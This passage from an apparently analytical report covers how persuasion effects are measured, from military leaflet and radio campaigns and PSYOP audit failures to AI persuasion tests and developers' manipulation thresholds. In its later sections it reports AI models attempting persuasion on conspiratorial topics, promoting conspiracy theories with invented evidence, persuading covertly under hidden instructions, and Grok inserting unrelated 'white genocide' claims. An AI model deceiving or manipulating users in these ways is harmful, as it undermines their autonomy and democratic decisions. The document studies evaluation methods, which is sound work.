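| 90% | 21% | 5% |
| 98% | 20% | 20% |
| 99.5% | 20% | 50% |

In the third row, seeing a leaflet made no difference to a soldier's chance of surrendering. In the last row, soldiers who saw one were less likely to surrender. All four rows are consistent with the same survey of prisoners.

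Finding the missing number would help a lot, but it would not show whether the leaflets caused the surrenders, because soldiers in different places had different chances both of seeing a leaflet and of surrendering. In the next example, the leaflets have no effect.

| | Front line | Rear | Whole army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Saw a leaflet | 99% | 79% | 89% |
| Surrender rate among those who saw one | 38% | 2% | 22% |
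| Surrender rate among those who didn't | 38% | 2% | 3.6% |

Here too, 98 percent of those who surrender have seen a leaflet. In the army as a whole, soldiers who saw one are about six times as likely to surrender, but only because most of those who didn't see one are in the rear, where few surrender. Comparing soldiers within each location removes this false effect. In a real army, the assessor would also have to account for hunger, bombing, the state of the primary group and other differences, some of which nobody recorded.

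The PSYOP units in the Gulf heard mostly from one side of this comparison. *The 13th Psychological Operations Battalion (EPW)* (Noll, 1993) describes a battalion that tested messages on prisoners before and after the messages were used. According to Psywarrior's *The 4th Psychological Operations Group (Airborne)*, commanders also adjusted their campaigns using "direct indicators" from deserters and defectors. Neither group includes soldiers who read a leaflet and stayed at their posts. Interviewing such soldiers after the war could have supplied the missing number, though their memories might be poor. During the war, some would have had good reason to deny seeing a leaflet. Iraqi soldiers reported that men caught with one would be buried up to the neck in sand for an hour and then beaten.

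### Defection in Vietnam

In Vietnam, the Chieu Hoi ("open arms") programme offered amnesty to communist fighters who defected to the South Vietnamese side. Leaflets and broadcasts advertised the offer. The number of defectors is a direct indicator, but it combines the effect of the message with that of the amnesty. A fighter who defected after hearing about the offer from a relative would be counted even if he had never seen a leaflet. To separate the two effects, an assessor would have to compare places where the same offer was available but the publicity differed.

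Hosmer judges that defections and surrenders in Vietnam were low because the communist forces had good morale, strict control over their troops and enough food, and seldom came under sustained attack. Citing Thayer (1985), Hosmer notes that, except during the 1968 Tet offensive, US forces fired about 70 percent of their artillery rounds when combat was light or inactive. Communist units often withdrew from a battle within an hour and then had time to recover.

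A negative indicator, such as a low number of defectors, doesn't show that the leaflets had no effect, because even fewer troops might have defected without them. It also doesn't show that the same leaflets would fail against hungry troops under constant attack.

Hosmer's comparison of Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf gives better evidence than any count from one war. Sustained attacks, the resulting food shortages and timely ground offensives consistently led to mass surrender, while intense and well-made PSYOP did not necessarily do so. In Korea, surrenders stopped once the United Nations forces stopped putting effective combat pressure on the enemy. This suggests that leaflets usually need other pressures to work, but three wars are a small sample and differed in many other ways. Another limitation is that the Air Force commissioned the study to find ways of increasing the psychological impact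 of airpower, much as Jones was writing about his own profession's work.

### Using hills to measure the effect of radio

Studying radio broadcasts avoids some of the problems with prisoner surveys. Hills block FM signals, so two villages equally far from a transmitter may have very different reception. If the hills are unrelated to the behaviour being studied, these differences in reception can partly substitute for random assignment. Researchers call this a *natural experiment*.

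Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, used this idea to study the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that originated in Uganda. Radio stations in Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic and South Sudan broadcast messages encouraging its fighters to defect. The researchers collected data on these broadcasts, divided the region into grid cells and followed each cell over time. In simplified form, the comparison is

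*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *βm*ᵢₜ + *e*ᵢₜ,

where *y* is an outcome such as the number of deaths in cell *i* at time *t*, and *m* is the intensity of the messages that a radio there could receive. The term *a* covers everything about a cell that stays the same, such as its distance from a border. The term *b* covers changes that affect all cells alike, such as a new policy towards defectors. What remains is *β*, the effect of more messaging, and an error term *e*.

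More defection messaging increased defections and reduced deaths, violence against civilians and clashes with security forces. The American Economic Association reports that the strength of the results surprised the researchers. The study measured the outcomes the broadcasts were meant to affect, so it didn't have to rely on prisoners' accounts of their own motives.

But as the LRA lost fighters, it looted more to survive, a harm that an assessment counting only defections would have missed. Higher cotton prices also made the broadcasts more effective, while higher peanut prices made them less effective, and the researchers couldn't pinpoint why. We should therefore be careful about applying the result to another rebel group or economy.

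The method has several assumptions:

- **Hills must not affect the trend in violence by another route.** Rebels may hide in hills, and soldiers may find it harder to reach them there. Comparing each cell with its own past removes any constant difference of this kind. It would not remove the effect of a new army offensive that reached only the flat, well-covered areas.
- **Stations must not time their broadcasts to changes that were coming anyway.** If they started new programmes just as the LRA was already collapsing nearby, the messages would get too much credit. Researchers can check whether violence was already falling before the broadcasts began.
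- **Violence must not simply move.** If fighters avoided areas with good reception, violence would fall there and rise elsewhere, and the comparison would overstate the total reduction.
- **Coverage isn't the same as listening.** The estimate is therefore much like an intention-to-treat effect, and the effect on fighters who actually listened could be larger.

*Propaganda and Combat Motivation* (Barber and Miller, 2019) applied a similar idea to a government's propaganda to its own side. The researchers combined records of German soldiers' performance in the Second World War with estimates of each soldier's potential exposure to Nazi radio. Soldiers with higher potential exposure were more likely to receive decorations for valour. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the soldiers' social and economic background, features of their home districts such as urbanisation,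 and indirect measures of how much combat they had seen.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the LRA because it rests mainly on comparing different soldiers. The researchers must assume that, after their adjustments, soldiers with more exposure would otherwise have been as likely to win medals as soldiers with less. If the regime built its transmitters near especially loyal districts, loyalty could explain both the exposure and the medals. Medals are also an imperfect measure of motivation, since an officer has to notice the brave act and recommend the soldier.

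The finding is compatible with Shils and Janowitz. Comrades may matter most to a soldier while propaganda still makes some difference, and a medal for valour is a different outcome from surrender. But the finding is evidence against the claim that ideological messages had no effect on German soldiers.

### Did AI sway an election?

Claims about AI and elections often rest on the kinds of indicators that the Army collects. Suppose a candidate's supporters use AI to write thousands of messages, and the candidate wins by more than the polls predicted. The win is a positive, direct indicator, but without a comparison it can't show that the messages helped. If a platform removes the accounts that posted them, or a government protests, that is like jamming a broadcast. Such a response shows that someone took the campaign seriously, and may also be evidence of who ran it.

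Surveys of voters can have the same flaw as the prisoner surveys. A survey might find that 60 percent of people who switched to the winning candidate had asked a chatbot about the election, but we would still need the figure for people who didn't switch. If it is also 60 percent, there is no sign of an effect. If it is 30 percent, the chatbot may have persuaded people, or undecided voters may have been more likely to ask one.

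We can sometimes show that a claim is implausible without measuring the effect. Each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. To reverse the result, a campaign therefore needs net switches equal to slightly more than half the final margin. If *M* is the margin as a share of all votes and *r* is the share of voters whom the AI reached, the share of those people who must switch is

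*M* / (2*r*).

In an election with 10 million votes and a margin of one percentage point, an AI campaign that reached 2 percent of voters would have had to switch slightly more than 50,000 of those 200,000 people, or a quarter of them, to change the result. No model had that large an effect in the second experiment of the benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le, where conversations shifted 10 to 20 percent of people on a policy immediately afterwards. Changing a vote is probably harder. With a margin of 0.1 points, the same campaign would need to switch only 2.5 percent of the people it reached, so the claim that it changed the result would be harder to dismiss. The calculation leaves out people whom AI persuades to vote or to stay at home, each of whom changes the margin by one vote instead of two.

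Showing that AI made no difference is just as hard. A poll with a margin of error of three points cannot rule out a half-point change, which could decide a close election. Even if polls stay stable, two AI campaigns might have cancelled each other out, or one might have prevented a decline. It is easier to support the claim that any effect was probably smaller than a certain size. For the covert accounts described earlier, that limit would be low because they had so few readers.

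### Designs that could tell

Unlike a leaflet unit, an AI company can control which version of its product each person receives. Suppose a company plans to add a safeguard that makes its chatbot present both sides when people ask about an election. It could turn the safeguard on for a random half of its users a few weeks before the rest. The difference between the two groups would show how much the ordinary version had been influencing people compared with the safeguarded one. This is easier to justify than randomly assigning voters to a chatbot that tries to persuade them, though the company should still seek outside ethical review and protect users' privacy.

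The main obstacle is that most users never ask about the election, which dilutes the measured effect. Suppose turnout is about 50 percent, only 2 percent of users ask about the election, and the safeguard changes turnout among those people by five points. Averaged over all users, the effect is 0.1 points, and detecting it with 80 percent power takes about 3.9 million people per group. Comparing only the users who asked about the election takes about 1,600 per group. That comparison is fair as long as the safeguard can't affect who asks. A company can ensure this by using only each person's first question and assigning the version before answering it.

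Official records show who voted, but not for whom. Researchers would need surveys to study the choice of candidate, and surveys carry the usual risk of uneven dropout.

A *staggered release* is useful when a feature has to launch in whole regions at once. The company draws lots to decide which regions get it first, and researchers compare these with regions that don't have it yet. Launching in the largest cities first, the more natural commercial choice, would mix the effect of the feature with that of living in a large city. As with the two voting districts, the number of regions matters more than the number of users in each. Because an election takes place on one day, researchers need either many regions with the feature and many without it on that date, or regular surveys during the rollout.

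Researchers also have to choose the comparison regions carefully if the effect grows over time. Suppose a feature shifts opinion by one point in its first month and a total of three points by the end of its second, and the North gets it a month before the South. In the South's first month with the feature, opinion there moves by one point, while opinion in the North moves by another two. Using the North as the control would give an effect of 1 − 2 = −1, even though the feature moved opinion in the intended direction in both regions. Using a region that doesn't have the feature yet would give the correct answer of one point.

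If a company won't share its data or run an experiment, outsiders can look for accidental differences like those created by hills. A technical fault might cut off a chatbot in some districts during the last week of a campaign. Researchers could compare changes in turnout there with changes in similar districts that kept their service. A deliberate government block is much less useful, since a government that blocks a chatbot before an election may also be restricting newspapers and opposition parties. Even an accidental outage is useful only if it didn't affect voters in other ways, for example by also cutting off news sites.

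A platform that discovers a covert campaign's accounts should not leave them running just to preserve a control group, but it may already have the data for a comparison. Many feeds score posts and show each user only the highest-scoring ones. People for whom a campaign's post scored just high enough to appear should be very similar to people for whom it narrowly missed. If the platform surveyed both groups, without revealing which posts it was interested in, the difference in their answers would estimate the post's effect on people near the cut-off. It would not estimate the effect on the campaign's most devoted followers, because for them the post would have scored well above the cut-off.

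## How military assessments went wrong in practice

The Army's manuals tell units to define a narrow audience, take a baseline before a campaign and distinguish the number of messages sent from their effect. Reviewers found that units in Iraq and Afghanistan often skipped these steps. War made measurement harder, but many of the mistakes came from badly written contracts, staff turnover and the need to justify a budget, so an AI company could make them too.

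### What the reviewers concluded

In 2004, Army evaluators of the campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq concluded that PSYOP had "produced much less than expected and perhaps less than claimed", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Psychological Operations Test Military Aptitude*.

Lamb's *Review of Psychological Operations* (2005), a study for the Pentagon, was somewhat more favourable. Lamb found that PSYOP could produce modest effects cheaply, particularly when soldiers asked a specific audience for a specific action, such as surrendering. Yet most of the resources went into shaping broad attitudes, although foreign audiences didn't regard the American military as a credible source. These broader campaigns also had too little audience analysis and feedback. Lamb recommended concentrating on specific requests, partly because their results are easier to measure. That would help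 a unit learn from its work, though the easiest effects to measure may not be the most important.

*U.S. Military Information Operations in Afghanistan* (Munoz, 2012), a RAND study for the Marine Corps, covered 2001 to 2010. Munoz found that some operations achieved their objectives and others backfired, and that the campaign as a whole became less effective as Afghans grew disenchanted with the foreign occupation. Locker (2014) wrote in USA Today that the study had found the efforts were not working, which is harsher than Munoz's own account.

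In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reached similar conclusions about military influence programmes in 22 countries. USA Today obtained the unpublished report. According to the newspaper's article, *Report raps military propaganda efforts as ineffective* (Vanden Brook, 2013), the Pentagon tracked the programmes inadequately, their impact was unclear, and the military didn't know whether it was addressing the right foreign audiences. The Pentagon had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the programmes since 2005.

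These reviews are better evidence about how effectiveness was measured than about whether the messages persuaded people, because reviewers can identify missing measurements but can't go back and take them. Lamb's team regarded the existing measures of performance as inadequate, so it compared the Army's methods with those of commercial communicators and relied heavily on interviews, briefings and situation reports. The Marine Corps asked Munoz to judge effectiveness by how well the messages suited their audiences.

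### Vague audiences

In a summary of six reviews, the DoD Inspector General (2015) describes a set of contracts for communication work in Iraq that covered both MISO and public affairs without separating their audiences. Unlike MISO, public affairs may address Americans. Officials had planned the contracts for MISO and then added public affairs. The auditors found no evidence that anyone intended MISO for Americans, but they concluded that the contracts may not have met the military's needs. An assessor working from such a contract would also have had trouble deciding whose opinions to measure.

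In a finished report, this failure usually appears as a single figure for "the population", with no description of the groups within it. A reader of an AI evaluation should check that it describes the participants, including their prior views, and gives separate results for any subgroups the researchers chose in advance.

### Missing baselines

Readers can easily overlook a missing baseline when a report gives an encouraging current figure. If 62 percent of residents trust the police, that could be a large improvement or a sharp decline, depending on last year's figure.

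Sometimes the baseline is measured too late. American PSYOP in Afghanistan began in 2001, and RAND's *U.S. Military's Efforts to Influence Afghan Population Have Grown Less Effective* (2012) reports Munoz's view that these efforts appear to have succeeded in the first few years. But in RAND's full study, the chart of Afghan opinions on the country's direction starts in 2004, and the chart of Afghan ratings of American work starts in 2005. Neither shows how opinion changed in the earliest years, so the favourable judgement of that period has to rest on other evidence.

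A late baseline can also make a campaign look worse than it was. Suppose messages raised support for a policy from 50 to 70 percent before the first poll, and support then fell to 60 percent by the second. The polls would show a ten-point fall, although support was still ten points higher than before the campaign.

Readers of an AI experiment can similarly check whether participants gave their opinions before the conversation or, if they didn't, whether there was a randomly assigned control group for comparison.

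### Activity counted as effect

Holzmann and O'Connell describe a team that hands out 500 handbills in each of two cities every Wednesday for a month, asking people to report crimes to an emergency line. Teams in this position often report the total of 4,000 handbills as a measure of effectiveness, when it is only a measure of performance.

Such counts are much easier to inflate online. In a programme called WebOps, contractors for US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, used invented identities on social media to discourage people from joining the Islamic State. The Associated Press investigated the programme in 2017, and CBS Miami carried its findings in full in *US Military Botches Online Fight Against Islamic State*. Several workers said that employees and managers routinely inflated the number of "engagements", the programme's term for interactions with potential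 recruits. One former worker said staff could program a single tweet to go to everyone on a list every five minutes until the next day. The resulting report might claim 5,000 engagements. At that rate, each account would receive 288 tweets in 24 hours, so a list of 17 accounts would produce 4,896 engagements.

The count also doesn't measure the quality of the messages. Translators repeatedly confused the Arabic words for "salad" and "authority", and people on social media mocked the resulting references to the "Palestinian salad". A tweet with this mistake would presumably have counted as much as a good one.

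A report's large numbers are a warning sign when they all describe what the sender did, such as messages sent or hours broadcast. The equivalent in an AI evaluation is a headline figure that counts conversations or the arguments the model produced, rather than measuring change in people's opinions or behaviour.

### Programmes that score themselves

In August 2009 the Army hired one company, Leonie Industries, both to produce messages in Afghanistan and to assess them. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Contract and Controls Over Information Operations Assessments in Afghanistan Should Be Strengthened* (2013), the contract didn't separate the two jobs clearly enough to prevent the appearance of a conflict of interest. It also lacked measurable standards, which made it harder for the supervising official to judge the company's work objectively. The official's job included checking monthly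 invoices that listed the products Leonie had made, again a measure of performance.

The task force's commander denied that Leonie was assessing its own work, but agreed that the procedures should be tightened to remove that impression. The auditors described a risk to the assessments' objectivity but didn't establish that any particular assessment was biased.

The conflict of interest was plainer in WebOps. Colsa, the company that ran the programme, had its own team score the online conversations for signs that people were becoming less militant. In 2014 more than 40 Defense Department data specialists evaluated the programme and found that any two analysts had only a 69 percent chance of agreeing on how to score an interaction. One evaluator said that useful conclusions required at least 90 percent agreement.

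Here is a simplified example of why the difference matters. Suppose scorers sort comments into two categories, militant and tolerant. They make mistakes independently and are equally likely to misjudge either kind. If two scorers agree with probability *A*, a real change in the share of tolerant comments shrinks in the data by a factor of

√(2*A* − 1).

At 69 percent agreement, the factor is 0.62, so a real rise of ten percentage points would appear as about six. At 90 percent agreement, the same rise would appear as about nine.

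Self-scoring is hard to spot in a report that omits who wrote the questions and who scored the answers. An AI evaluation should therefore state who scored the answers, whether the scorers knew which model or group each answer came from, and how often they agreed.

### Staff who leave before the work is finished

The same task force in Afghanistan also struggled to keep its methods from one rotation of troops to the next. One of its first units wrote a detailed plan, then decided to move the details into permanent procedures, but went home before finishing them. A task force official told the DoD Inspector General that no later unit had finished them either. The assessment branch received its first formal procedures in December 2012, more than three years after the contract with Leonie began. The auditors still wanted more detail on how staff should write survey questions and check the contractor's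 data.

These gaps can create false trends. If one unit asks "Do you trust the local police?" and the next asks "Do the local police keep you safe?", the figures may jump even if nobody's opinion has changed. Readers should be suspicious of a sudden change that coincides with a handover, or of an indicator that disappears when a new unit arrives.

Turnover also makes it harder to learn from old campaigns. Holzmann and O'Connell complain that assessment results end up deep in folders on local drives, where nobody opens them again. Staff shortages probably add to the problem. In 2024 the inspector general found that the Army had failed to staff its PSYOP units, according to The Intercept (2024).

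AI developers also change their tests often, so readers of a report that compares two models need to know whether both faced the same questions, instructions and scoring, or whether the developer reran the older model on the changed test.

### Pressure to show success

Three former members of the WebOps scoring team told the Associated Press that a manager had encouraged them to report progress against radicalism even if they weren't making any. One said that when she asked how the scoring worked, the manager's answer came down to "the bread we put on the table for our children". Scores were supposed to show progress, but not so much that the threat no longer justified the funding. The manager declined to comment.

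Unreliable scoring makes this kind of pressure harder to detect. In the example above, suppose that 20 percent of comments are really tolerant. With 69 percent agreement, the scorers would label about 32 percent as tolerant and 68 percent as militant. If they relabelled one in eleven of the "militant" comments as tolerant, the reported share of tolerant comments would rise by six points, the same rise that a genuine ten-point improvement would produce. An auditor who rechecked a sample might not notice the relabelling, because the scorers already disagree about nearly a third of comments.

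The Defense Department's specialists recommended outside oversight of WebOps. One of them said that managers resisted, and that an officer argued the programme couldn't function if assessment constantly distracted its staff. Colonel Victor Garcia, who had led the division in charge of WebOps, disputed that account. He said the programme was succeeding and its data received enough scrutiny.

Most of the critics spoke anonymously, and some had left the company unhappy. But several independently described manipulated data, and the Associated Press obtained the specialists' report, which documents the poor agreement between scorers. The GAO examined oversight of WebOps in 2015, but its report is classified, so the public can't compare its findings with the workers' accounts.

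Other programmes besides WebOps were also under pressure. Holzmann and O'Connell describe PSYOP staff defending their funding by presenting indicators in a way that exaggerates success, or by claiming credit for changes unrelated to their messages. A report written under this pressure may show progress in every period and never mention a message that failed.

An AI developer may have the opposite temptation, to understate how persuasive its model is, because a low score makes the model look safer. In either case, the reader should check whether the researchers registered their measures and analysis before seeing the data, and whether they published all the results they had planned to collect.

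### What defenders of the programmes reply

The difficulty of working in a war excuses a small or unrepresentative sample, but not counting one tweet 5,000 times. Soldiers can't safely interview people in territory the enemy controls, and the people they can reach may not answer honestly. According to Munoz, Afghans in contested areas feared that their government couldn't protect them from the Taliban after foreign troops left. Someone with that fear has good reason to hide a favourable opinion from a pollster.

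Defenders can also point to programmes that appeared to work. In Iraq, the American-led force collected statistics on Iraqi opinion to gauge MISO's contribution, and the trend was positive, according to the DoD Inspector General. Senior commanders credited MISO with a large part in improving security, and one said it had contributed to the decline in violence. These commanders knew the situation well, but they were judging their own campaign. The United States had also sent extra troops and allied with Sunni tribes against al-Qaeda, and the trend alone can't separate the effects of those measures from MISO's.

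Munoz's favourable examples are more specific. The biggest successes came from face-to-face communication, including meetings with councils of elders and personal relationships with Afghan journalists. Products about particular acts of Taliban terrorism, such as destroying schools and killing teachers, helped discredit the insurgents. These examples are evidence that PSYOP sometimes works. But Munoz found that some well-made messages lost credibility because of events outside the PSYOP units' control, so a campaign's failure doesn't prove its messages were bad.

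Defenders are also right that a campaign may save lives even if nobody measures its effect, but an unmeasured campaign could also be doing harm. In 2003 an American information operations officer made posters that mocked Saddam Hussein, for example by depicting him as Homer Simpson. Iraqis reacted with fury, and US forces took casualties in the resulting clashes, according to a passage from Lamb that the Federation of American Scientists quotes. People who want to continue a programme therefore need some evidence that it helps, just as a developer needs to test a model before calling it unpersuasive.

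### RAND's remedies

In 2015 RAND published a practitioners' handbook and a longer desk reference, both called *Assessing and Evaluating DoD Efforts to Inform, Influence, and Persuade*. The Pentagon was then spending more than $250 million a year on influence efforts. RAND's advice addresses most of the failures above, and much of it is ordinary practice in evaluating public programmes.

The first step is to write a better objective. RAND recommends objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. For example, "Increase participation in democratic institutions" could become "Raise turnout among the town's registered 18-to-24-year-olds from 42 to 46 percent at the next election." To write the second version, planners have to name an audience, find a baseline and decide in advance how large a change would count as success, which makes it harder to present a trivial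 change as a success later.

Next, planners write down a **theory of change**, which explains how an activity is supposed to produce the result. Small Wars Journal's *Foundations for Assessment* gives the example of training and arming people to increase stability. If the training goes well but stability doesn't improve, measuring only those two things won't explain why. Planners therefore keep asking how one step leads to the next, and add the missing steps. There is no fixed rule for when to stop, but too much detail makes the diagram unusable. Paul (2017), in *Assessing and Evaluating Department of Defense Efforts to Inform, Influence, and Persuade*, recommends working backwards from the objective, which helps expose bad assumptions and possible obstacles.

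RAND also distinguishes *programme failure*, where the planned activity didn't happen properly, from *theory failure*, where it happened but didn't lead to the expected result. Here is how the distinction could work for posters telling young people the date of an election.

| Did the posters go up? | Do more young people know the date? | Did turnout rise? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Programme failure: nobody has tested the idea yet |
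| Yes | No | No | People didn't notice, understand or remember the posters |
| Yes | Yes | No | Theory failure: knowing the date wasn't enough |
| No | No | Yes | Something else raised turnout |

If the unit had recorded only the posters and the turnout, it couldn't have told the second row from the third. It might have printed more posters when the problem was that the last bus left at 5 p.m. Likewise, a model may score low on persuasion only because it refused to argue for the position.

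Assessors need to start before the campaign ends if they are to detect failure early. RAND separates *formative* evaluation, which helps design and test a message, from *process* evaluation, which checks whether the work is going as planned, and *summative* evaluation, which measures the final result. A formative test with a few Iraqis might have stopped the Homer Simpson posters. Munoz likewise recommends testing messages with local focus groups before release and with opinion surveys afterward.

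Paul advises using several measures and making sure that they can reveal failure as well as success. A count of handbills can't reveal failure because it can only go up, but calls to the emergency line could fall, and a survey could show that people distrust the line. Paul also suggests using existing data where possible and measuring only as precisely as the decision requires, which matters to a unit with few staff.

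In the desk reference, RAND also cautions against "junk arithmetic". For example, a headquarters might code districts as 1 for bad, 2 for fair and 3 for good, then report an average of 2.0. That average could mean that every district is fair, or that half are good and half are bad. The same problem can arise when a developer combines several persuasion tests into one score, especially since model rankings often differ between tests. The desk reference includes a checklist that someone outside the programme can use to judge the quality of an assessment.

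The military was slow to act on such advice. In 2012 US Special Operations Command sought bids for a "Global Assessment Program" to measure the effects of its campaigns, but never awarded the contract because of budget issues, as Locker reports. By January 2014 the command was preparing to try again with a "Global Research Assessment Program", according to Roll Call's *Do Military Propaganda Efforts Work?* (2014). In *Information Operations*, Munoz and Dick (2015) found little progress on measures of effectiveness in the five years since the period Munoz had studied. In 2021 participants in a defence workshop were still calling for better ways to measure how American actions affect what people think (NSI, 2021).

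## Using persuasion results in safety decisions

AI developers use persuasion tests to help decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. They disagree about how much weight the results deserve. Google DeepMind lists manipulation as a possible severe risk alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its equivalent list in 2025.

### The European code of practice

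The EU's AI Act sets extra obligations for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. A code of practice gives them a voluntary way to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code's safety and security chapter requires companies to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies estimate each risk's likelihood and severity and decide whether the level is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

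By February 2026 the code had 29 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Signatories that provide the most advanced models have therefore promised to assess manipulation, even if their own safety frameworks leave it out.

The code gives developers little guidance on what to test. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) criticises it for mentioning democratic processes only in an appendix, under manipulation, in language too abstract to act on. The comment calls for the code to name concrete threats such as vote suppression. Army planners would recognise the problem, since "harmful manipulation" is about as hard to measure as "a safe and secure environment". A developer might run a good experiment on whether its model changes policy opinions and never check whether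 the model will help someone send voters to the wrong polling station.

The code's signatories also discuss evidence gathered after release. At a meeting on 17 July, the European Commission's AI Office considered how information on real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. For persuasion, that information would include how often political subjects come up, which laboratory experiments cannot measure.

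### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the "critical capability level" for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and expects it may change a lot.

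The definition leaves plenty to judgement because it puts no number on "substantially". It also requires changes in both beliefs and behaviour, so on a literal reading, a model that shifted opinions by 20 points but had no effect on what people did would not meet it.

Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations". Testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined user could, for example by giving it extra tools and computing power. They also set an alert threshold that the model should reach before it reaches the critical level. If the model reaches the alert threshold, staff examine how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. A model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards and a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve its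 release.

That body can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what models other companies offer. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, one more release may add little risk. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but if every developer followed it, each could use the others' releases to justify its own.

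If the assessment finds that a model has not reached any threshold, Google DeepMind considers its risk acceptable. If a test missed a real effect, the model would therefore pass without a safety case for manipulation. For biological and some other risks, the company also tracks a lower level that triggers lighter precautions, but it has not set one for manipulation.

Some of the tests are controlled experiments. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design in which researchers record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign them to a baseline without AI, a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, or a model steered less explicitly. Afterwards the researchers measure attitudes again, observe behaviour and debrief everyone. They assess efficacy (whether manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model attempts it).

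Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on manipulation, more than on either cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These pages cover threat models, the assessment against the critical level and independent testing. The chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyberattacks and for weapons but none for manipulation. The company evidently takes measuring manipulation seriously, but assessing it at length does not test safeguards against it.

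### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from "low" to "critical". The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has three tracked categories, and persuasion isn't one of them.

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the revision also introduced five criteria: a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible.

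Persuasion may fail at least two of these criteria. Different tests often rank the same models differently, which counts against "measurable". Most of the opinion change in experiments fades within months, which counts against "irreversible". But an election result stands even if voters change their minds a month later, so the fading is less reassuring than it seems.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he was "definitely not okay with" dropping persuasion. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who welcomed the update overall but criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. His criticism matters particularly for persuasion because *Levers* found that extra training made a small model much more persuasive.

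OpenAI's approach shifts attention from what a model can do to how people use it. That suits a chatbot on the company's own servers, where staff can look for misuse and close accounts, but it doesn't work for models such as GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI has still promised to keep assessing its most advanced models for manipulation, because it signed the European code.

### Anthropic, xAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

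Anthropic has made the same promise by signing the code. It also publishes information about reach. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* analyzed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026 and found that about 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. That is eleven times the share mentioned earlier for elections or voting, so an estimate of reach depends heavily on which conversations count as opportunities to persuade.

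Outsiders have tested whether Claude and its competitors will attempt harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-4o and two Gemini models almost always tried to persuade on controversial and conspiratorial topics, though less often on plainly harmful ones. In a later round, GPT and Claude had improved and Gemini had got worse. These tests measure willingness, so a model can improve on them without becoming any less able to persuade, and it can still comply with a different request. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories effectively when it had permission to invent evidence.

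xAI assesses manipulation too. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it is one of three dual-use capabilities, next to cybersecurity and weapons.

Some of the most alarming percentages come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Liu and colleagues had ten models try to reverse a simulated voter's opinion. The models succeeded in 82.2 to 98.8 percent of attempts. In a second test, on manipulating votes, the success rates were 65.3 to 94.4 percent. Both tests used another language model as the target of persuasion.

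The first test counts any movement in the intended direction as a success, however small. GPT-5.2 and Doubao-Seed-1.8 had nearly the same success rate (82.6 and 82.2 percent), but Doubao's average shift was about a third larger. Doubao had the lowest success rate in the first test and the highest in the second. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between success rates in the two tests is about 0.10. It rises to 0.47 if we rank the models in the first test by average shift instead. With ten models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

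Liu and colleagues conclude that recent reasoning models are much more persuasive than earlier ones, but they also attribute the high success rates to a "compliance-obedience bias" in the model being persuaded. If that model gives in to almost anyone, a success rate of 98.8 percent is weak evidence of the persuader's ability. The results are useful for deciding how to protect AI agents from each other, but an election official couldn't use them to estimate how many voters a model would sway.

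### Do laboratory results overstate the danger?

Simon, who sees attention as a bottleneck, doubts that AI persuasion will matter as much as some people claim. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, who ran the eight-week field experiment, argue that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Their best evidence is the tenfold gap between the hidden instruction and the single open conversation.

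They also think that a company would put users off by making its chatbot push harder. They took the opening messages of 437 conversations in which the chatbot had made its argument covertly, and generated new replies under an instruction to persuade openly. A model trained to predict users' preferences scored the original, subtler replies 0.41 SD higher. This is only a model's prediction, but it fits participants' own reports that even the restrained chatbot made them less willing to keep using it. Hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could detect it by asking the same questions repeatedly and watching for a change.

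People who want thresholds based on capability reply that a company can change a chatbot's reach after the test. The field experiment is good evidence for this. Late in the experiment, the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics, which nearly doubled the chatbot's reach in three weeks. They estimate that this would have taken another 11 weeks without those two small changes. Some companies may also make less subtle changes. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

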